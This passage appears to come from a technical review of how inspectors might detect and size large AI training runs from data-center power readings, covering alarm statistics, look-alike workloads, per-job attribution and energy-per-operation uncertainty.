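With 288 five-minute windows in a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. If false alarms were independent, the site would have a 94% chance of at least one on any given day, so a single flagged window can't count as evidence of a violation.

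Kimpson and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the evidence. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run and calculate

p = (1 + number of those windows that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has an e-value of about 35. One just inside the top 1% has an e-value of 5, an average one about 0.7, and the lowest possible is 0.5. The inspector multiplies the e-values together as the windows come in and raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000. Two windows with the highest possible value would raise the alarm in ten minutes. Windows just inside the top 1% would take 25 minutes, because five are needed.

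The rule works like a fair bet. At a site without the large training run, the average value of e is 1, so an inspector who starts with one dollar and bets it all on every window should on average neither gain nor lose. The chance that a fair game ever turns one dollar into 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the player continues, so the inspector can check the total after every window without raising the false-alarm rate. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, the rule gave three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is compatible with the intended 0.1%. At the intended rate, an inspectorate that watched 100 sites and restarted the count each day would have to investigate a false alarm about every ten days.

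The restart matters because the product shrinks while a site is only serving inference. The typical e-value is then below 1, and the product falls by about 18% per window. Without a restart, it would be around 10^−24 after one day of serving. If training then began and every window had the highest possible e-value, the product would take about 90 minutes to reach 1,000 instead of ten minutes. After a month of serving, it would take about 39 hours, and a small run could be over by then. This problem doesn't arise in Kimpson and colleagues' tests because each simulated run fills the whole day.

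They also tried a simpler rule, which flags a site if it has too many alarms by a fixed time. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of windows, an innocent site would reach ten in a day less than once in 1,000 days. The rule wrongly flagged a site twice in the same 2,000 days, but the inspector has to fix the observation time in advance.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated ways to disguise training and found that the one that often escaped the tracker made training much more expensive.

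With either rule, a permitted workload that has a steady cycle would add to the evidence against the site in every window.

### Permitted loads with a similar cycle

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads that were not training a model to find out which ones look like training. They gave the inspector better tools than the tracker's single score: two classifiers that combine several measures of periodicity, and a random forest that uses the shape of the power trace. All three had separated ordinary training from the serving model perfectly, but they labelled at least 97% of the traces from each of the five other loads as training.

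One was an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves, slightly more than one second apart. Another was a program unrelated to AI that alternated between heavy and light work. A third was an oscillation in the hardware that controls the chips' power. The other two ran all or part of the training step but never changed a model's weights.

If two loads produce the same power trace, any classifier that uses only the trace will flag them equally often. An alarm from the tracker therefore shows only that a large part of the site is following a regular cycle of work and pauses. The inspector needs other evidence to establish that the cycle comes from training.

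Kimpson and colleagues name two kinds of ordinary inference that might cause false alarms. One is offline batch work, such as running a model on a large set of test questions, where the chips may repeat the same passes and transfers in step. The other is a pool of machines that run only prefill under constant load. At a facility meter, the power swings of separate replicas should mostly cancel out unless one scheduler starts all the replicas together.

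On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a power-control oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that appeared whenever the chip's load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. If the controllers on different chips oscillate independently, this oscillation should shrink relative to the synchronized power swing of a training job as the number of chips grows.

Gravitational-wave detectors also pick up hum from their own instruments, so astronomers keep a list of known frequencies to ignore. An inspector could make a similar list for each site, but would need access to the hardware to compile it, and might miss a training run whose power draw fluctuated at a listed frequency.

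### How far the simulation can be trusted

All the facility traces in the study are simulated. The serving model is weaker than the training model because nobody has compared it with a real fleet, whereas Ko and Zhu could base the training model on published measurements. The alarm threshold depends on the serving model, so the 1% false-alarm rate holds only if real serving resembles it. If real serving produced higher scores, the inspector would have to raise the threshold to keep that rate and would miss more training.

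Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector set the threshold from the site's own readings. The inspector would need a period when the site was certainly not training, which is hard to arrange without another way to check. They mention generating artificial comparison traces from each recording as an alternative, but did not test this.

Tests of other data center power models give reason for caution. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found two comparisons between a standard model and measurements from real data centers, both of which reported a mismatch. In one, the simulated current differed from the recorded current by 22% in a shallow voltage dip and by 112% in a deep one. These models describe how a site responds to grid faults, so the errors don't apply directly to a training cadence. Cheerla also found that studies of AI-driven oscillations almost always use artificial load profiles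 or ones derived from the computers' own telemetry. The review is a preprint, and one person coded all the documents.

A test on a single chip can't show whether one power meter at the facility could detect training, because the chip has no other chips to wait for. On one busy A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training cadence changed the power draw by only a few watts. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

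The closest evidence from a real grid comes from Dominion. A recording about a year long showed data center load rising and falling at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the pattern for a grid stability problem, but the recording showed that it came from the computers' workload. This confirms that a cycle inside a data center can be strong enough to measure from the grid, at a frequency that the tracker searches. Cheerla presents the recording in a discussion of AI training but doesn't say that the load was a training job, and the recording alone doesn't show whether it was.

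## Assigning power to separate jobs in a facility that trains and serves

Kimpson and colleagues tested their line detector on simulated sites where one job drew 90% of the AI power. Many real sites divide their chips more evenly, and some, like DeepSeek's, move servers between serving and training every day. Suppose a 100-megawatt site uses 20 megawatts for one training job and 80 for serving. If the job's power drops by 30% whenever its chips synchronize, the site's power drops by 6 megawatts, or 6%.

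An inspector's chance of finding that swing depends on how much the serving fleet's power fluctuates. With a thousand slightly correlated replicas, as assumed earlier, serving power would fluctuate by about 2.1%, or 1.7 megawatts. Those fluctuations are spread over many frequencies, while the training swing stays close to a single frequency, so the swing should be easy to find. If the fleet were as noisy as the simulated serving operation, whose power fluctuates by about 80% of its average, the noise would probably hide the swing.

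An inspector who finds the line still doesn't know how large the job is. In the fine-tuning tests by Patel and colleagues, chip power fell by between a quarter and four-fifths of its rated level. A 6-megawatt swing could therefore come from a 24-megawatt job whose power falls by a quarter or a 7.5-megawatt job whose power falls by four-fifths. With H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts, the job would use between about 5,900 and 18,800 chips. The smaller job would reach 10^24 FLOP in five days and the larger one in a day and a half.

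The 20 megawatts could also belong to twenty separate one-megawatt jobs, each with its own cadence and a swing of 0.3 megawatts. Because the jobs aren't synchronized, their combined fluctuation would be about 22% of that of the single 20-megawatt job.

### Meters on racks and feeders

The simplest way to separate the jobs' power use is to measure each job's power directly. A submeter covers one part of a site, such as a rack or a feeder (a cable that supplies a group of racks). Operators already have many submeters. Guan, Bashir and colleagues (2023) note in *WattScope* that data centers measure server and rack power for billing and to manage heat. An inspector would still need independent meters or a way to check the operator's.

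At 50 kilowatts per rack, a 100-megawatt site has up to 2,000 racks. If training and serving use different feeders, a few dozen meters could be enough to measure the total power each uses. But if the scheduler places jobs on whichever servers are free, the inspector needs meters on the racks and has to work out which racks share a job.

Racks in the same training job pause together, which should help in assigning power to separate jobs. A computer could compare all two million pairs of racks and group those whose power rises and falls at the same times. The meters' clocks would have to agree to within a small fraction of a second, because a half-second error would make two synchronized racks whose power cycles once a second appear to alternate. This method is inferred from how training works, and none of the studies described here tested it.

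*Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of why a site's load suddenly falls. The computers may be doing less work, or some may have switched to batteries. The paper proves that, in steady conditions, a meter at the grid connection can't always distinguish the two. In its idealized model, a site with 80% of its equipment connected and working normally draws the same current as a fully connected site with 80% of its normal workload.

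Workload data for the whole site can resolve this ambiguity but may not show which part of the site disconnected. Data for each zone, meaning the equipment behind one breaker or backup supply, shows this too. The workload data must not change merely because a zone leaves the grid, so an inspector could collect it with meters between the backup supply and the servers. Albustami and colleagues tested their method on detailed simulations of three facilities.

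### Separating jobs by cadence

Two training jobs with different cadences produce two lines in the power spectrum, so an inspector could in principle count jobs with a single meter. The lines have a certain width, because the length of each cycle varies at random. Kimpson and colleagues give the width as approximately

2π × σ² × f

where f is the cadence and σ the relative variation in cycle length. With a cadence of 1 Hz and a variation of 10%, the line is about 0.06 Hz wide. Watching for longer doesn't narrow it.

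If the cadences of three jobs fall at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, there is a 33% chance that at least two are closer together than that width. With five jobs, the chance is 77%. Cadences can also drift past each other, and the inspector may then not know which line belongs to which job. The inspector could also mistake the extra lines at multiples of one job's cadence for other jobs.

Small jobs may produce hardly any spectral line. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, compared six recordings of fine-tuning on single servers with one from a rack whose servers were training together. In the rack, 30% of the variance in power lay between 0.2 and 1 Hz, compared with less than 4% on the single servers. The rack recording lasts only 152 seconds, so the exact share may not be typical.

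### Learned patterns from household meters

Engineers have long tried to identify household appliances from a home's electricity meter. The method, called non-intrusive load monitoring, looks for the individual loads p₁(t), p₂(t) and so on that add up to the measured total:

P(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + pₙ(t)

Many combinations of loads add up to the same total power, so the software has to learn the usual power pattern of each type of load. Large loads and regular ones, such as dryers and refrigerators, are easier to separate than small or erratic ones. Accuracy falls as a building contains more loads.

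Guan and colleagues adapted the method to servers that run several programs at once, and their error was often below about 10%. But no one can put a physical meter on a single program, so they constructed the power data by taking records of processor and memory use from Microsoft's and Google's clouds and converting them to watts using measurements from one ordinary server. The records have one reading every five minutes, which is too infrequent to show a training cadence. Their software also needs the cloud's scheduler to report how many programs of each type are running on each server, which is part of what an inspector is trying to find out.

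*The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) describes another system, FaasMeter, that divides a whole computer's power among short programs running at the same time. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that assigns each program the average amount of power it adds across every possible order of adding the programs. FaasMeter also depends on scheduling and utilization data from the operator.

Any method of dividing a facility's power among jobs has to account for power that belongs to no particular job. Guan and colleagues measured a server that drew 105 watts when idle, out of a maximum of 175, and they call the choice of how to divide that idle power largely subjective. A treaty that limited a training job's power would need a rule for counting idle power and cooling.

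### Matching power to requests and network traffic

The inspector could also estimate the power needed to serve the site's requests and subtract it from the total, as suggested for DeepSeek's service. With the errors of 5% and 11% that Wilkins and colleagues found, an estimate for 80 megawatts of serving would be off by 4 to 9 megawatts. The inspector could therefore notice 20 megawatts that serving doesn't account for, but not a one-megawatt job.

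The remainder won't necessarily be steady. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, modelled sites where batch jobs and inference share chips. At intermediate mixes, queued batch jobs filled the capacity that inference left idle, which smoothed the total power draw. Rapid changes remained because fluctuations in inference affected power draw more directly. An inspector might see a flat total even though the split between serving and other work changed all day.

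Internal network traffic could show what the remaining power is used for. If a group of racks exchanges balanced, gradient-sized traffic at the same rhythm as a line in the power spectrum, those racks probably belong to the job that causes the line, and the inspector could add up their power. This combination is still a proposal, because the network and power studies described so far used different systems.

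### Pausing a declared job

The inspector can also ask the operator to pause a job, then watch what changes. If the operator has declared one 20-megawatt training job, its line should disappear and the site's power should fall during the pause. If another line remains, something else on the site has a regular cycle.

The site's load will fall by less than the job's full power, because paused chips still draw some. In the model by Chaudhary and colleagues, a server with four H100s averages 2,491 watts when busy and 420 when idle. At that ratio, pausing a 20-megawatt job would reduce the load by about 16.6 megawatts. Serving power may change during the same minutes, so the inspector should repeat the test at different times and average the results.

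Several ordinary features of a data center could make the test unreliable. The scheduler may give the idle chips to other jobs, and filler software or a power floor may keep power consumption up. A site battery may spread the fall over several minutes. The meter at the grid connection might also record a fall because servers have switched to backup power, as Albustami and colleagues show.

The test would also leave about 15,700 H100s idle, so ten minutes would lose 2,600 chip-hours, plus the time to restart. The closest published work is *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026), in which Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi simulated a year at a 100-megawatt data center that slows individual jobs, according to their value, when the grid is short of power. They aimed to reduce the cost of meeting grid limits and did not test whether meter readings could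 be used to attribute power to a job.

| Method | Closest test | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Meters on racks or feeders | Rack meters are routine; simulated facilities for attributing sudden drops | Access and a wiring plan |
| Separating cadences | Simulated site with one dominant job | Nothing beyond access to the meter |
| Learned load patterns | Households; server power reconstructed from cloud records | Number and types of jobs |
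| Matching power to requests | Serving power measured on real servers, site simulated | Number, timing and length of requests |
| Pausing a declared job | Simulated site that slows jobs for the grid | A list of jobs and a pause on request |

### Power signatures on supercomputers

Supercomputer operators have a similar problem, because users sometimes run programs they have no permission for, such as cryptocurrency mining. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to recognize programs from the current drawn by one working rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The rack held 36 servers with ordinary processors, and a single sensor recorded its current 120 times a second. The researchers ran 12 scientific test programs 50 times each and left out two that finished too quickly.

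When one program ran at a time, a random forest recognized six of the other ten well. It made no errors on the three that drew the most current. But it identified only 3% of the recordings of the program CG, which it often confused with another program whose current was nearly constant. It also labelled many other programs as IS, a sorting program, so only 17% of its IS labels were correct.

Copos and Peisert imitated a shared rack by adding together recordings of different programs. Average accuracy fell with each program they added, mostly because of false identifications. One heavy program remained recognizable among ten others, with precision and recall of about 93%. They had limited success filtering out the other programs and left separating jobs to future research.

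Adding the recordings is reasonable for their rack, where each server ran only one program, but it may not work where jobs share a server. *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) notes that programs on one machine can interfere with each other, so their combined power may not equal the sum of their separate measurements.

Köhler and colleagues repeated the approach on a single server with two processors, using external meters that took 200 readings a second. They ran six known programs, one at a time. The macro-F1 score was 98% for versions whose threads share memory and 85% for versions whose processes exchange messages. They ran the message-exchanging versions at varying degrees of parallelism, and accuracy improved when they gave each degree its own label, so the same program can have a different signature when split differently.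 An inspector's library of training signatures might fail for the same reason when a job moves to a different number of chips.

Researchers have come closer to identifying the job itself by using on-chip telemetry. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used 60 seconds of readings from Nvidia V100 chips to distinguish 26 types of neural network. Accuracy reached 93% with readings from the middle of a job but only 83% with readings from the start, perhaps because all jobs begin by loading data. Power was one of seven signals, so an outside power meter might do worse. All the jobs were training, so the test doesn't show whether the method can separate training from serving.

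These studies suggest that an inspector could pick out a heavy job with a distinctive rhythm even among other work. A job with a steady power draw would be much harder to recognize, and power smoothing makes the draw of training steadier.

### A model of job arrivals and training cycles

A mixed site's power also changes as jobs start and finish. Chaudhary and colleagues combined these slow changes with the fast cycles inside each job. In the slow part of their model, jobs arrive at random, more often during the working day, and wait in a queue for free servers. Each takes between 1 and 256 servers. The computers' power, averaged over a minute, is then

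P = N × P_idle + N_busy × (P_busy − P_idle)

where N is the number of servers and N_busy the number with a job. Their example has 2,840 servers. With 60% of them busy, the idle power of all the servers comes to 1.2 megawatts and the jobs add 3.5. A new job on 256 servers adds 0.53 megawatts.

The fast part moves each job through five states: heavy computation, lighter computation, a gap between steps, synchronization and, occasionally, a checkpoint. If K of a job's B servers stay in step and the rest don't, the variance that these cycles cause is proportional to

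K² + (B − K)

By this formula, the power of 256 servers in step fluctuates 16 times as much as that of 256 independent servers.

In a comparison with the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues of a 10-megawatt site, not a metered facility, the model closely matched average power at four levels of occupancy. It was less accurate for the size of the fluctuations and the ratio of peak to average power. Chaudhary and colleagues say no one has published a measurement of how closely servers stay in step across a whole facility. They also leave serving for later work, so their model covers only the training part of a mixed site.

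An inspector could estimate a job's size from the step in power when it starts or stops. Household monitoring uses the same idea, since only a few appliances are likely to switch on or off within a short interval. In Azure, serving power changed by at most 11.8% of provisioned power within 40 seconds, which would be about 9 megawatts for an 80-megawatt fleet. A 20-megawatt job that started all at once would cause a larger step than that, but a half-megawatt job could easily be mistaken for an ordinary change in demand.

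### The same energy, different amounts of computation

Even if the inspector knew exactly how much energy a job used, they would still be uncertain how much computation it did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100's energy use per operation under different conditions, using the chip's own energy counter, which they trusted for a laboratory test.

| What changes | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
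|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Values in the data | 1.88 |
| Where the chip stores the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Longer number formats use more circuitry. The data also affect energy use, because transistors use energy when they switch and some values cause more switching than others. Energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage, which the chip adjusts along with its clock speed.

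Kimpson and colleagues then calculated β, the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading can't rule out. They express it as a share of all the operations the chip could have performed in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ (h × (r_high − r_low) + E ÷ C) ÷ r_min , (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work takes between r_low and r_high of energy per operation, and undeclared work takes at least r_min. E is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for anything other than computing, C is the chip's capacity over the period, and γ is how much faster the chip could work in another number format.

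The first limit is the energy that the inspector can't attribute with certainty, divided by the least energy an operation can use. The second is the capacity that the declared work leaves free. As declared work increases, the first limit rises because more energy is uncertain, while the second falls because less capacity is free, so β is highest at an intermediate amount of declared work.

On an A100, the peak was 1.16, reached when declared work used 42% of capacity. This already assumes the inspector has confirmed the declared number format. The value can exceed 1 because the chip performs twice as many operations per second in a shorter format. It is a cautious upper bound that combines the least favorable value of each quantity. In actual runs with equal energy use, computation differed by up to 41% of capacity.

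| Condition added to those above it | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Inspector confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Inspector reruns the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles one of two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| Chip stays warm, with data loaded, throughout | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed during the original work, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. They also had to assume how closely the inspector's hardware would match the operator's. The third row depends on restricting what the undeclared work could be, and an inspector may not be able to justify that restriction.

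They offer no version of the bound for many chips, but if the same 5.9% applied to 100 megawatts of H100 servers, or about 78,000 chips, the uncertainty would be roughly 4 × 10^23 operations a day. At that rate, it would reach the treaty's upper threshold in two and a half days.

### Four questions when small training jobs are allowed

At a site where all training is forbidden, an inspector mainly needs to know whether any is taking place. If the site is allowed to run small training jobs, detecting training is not enough to show a violation. The inspector also has to determine which job a signal comes from, how large that job is and whether the rules permit it.

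| Question | Most useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is any training present? | A regular cadence in site power, or gradient exchange between machines | Other loads can have a similar cadence |
| Which job is it? | Rack meters and network taps that show the same group of machines, or a pause of the declared job | Jobs may share racks or have similar cadences |
| How large is it? | The number of machines in the group, their power and how long they run | Efficiency and energy per operation vary |
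| Is it permitted? | The operator's declarations and approvals, checked against the measured size | Several small jobs may belong to one run |

Suppose the operator of the 100-megawatt site has declared twenty training jobs of one megawatt each. An alarm from a site meter would be unsurprising. But if rack meters showed that racks drawing 20 megawatts in total were pausing in step, the inspector would have evidence of one large job. The inspector would not need to calculate its FLOP precisely, because the job would be twenty times as large as any on the list.

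Small jobs are harder to judge near a threshold. A one-megawatt job on about 780 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in nine hours and 10^24 in 37 days. If two eight-hour jobs ran on successive nights, an inspector couldn't tell from their power draw whether they trained separate models or whether the second continued from the first job's checkpoint. If it did continue, the two jobs together would exceed the 10^22 threshold, although each would stay below it. The inspector would need records of which checkpoint each job loaded and saved.
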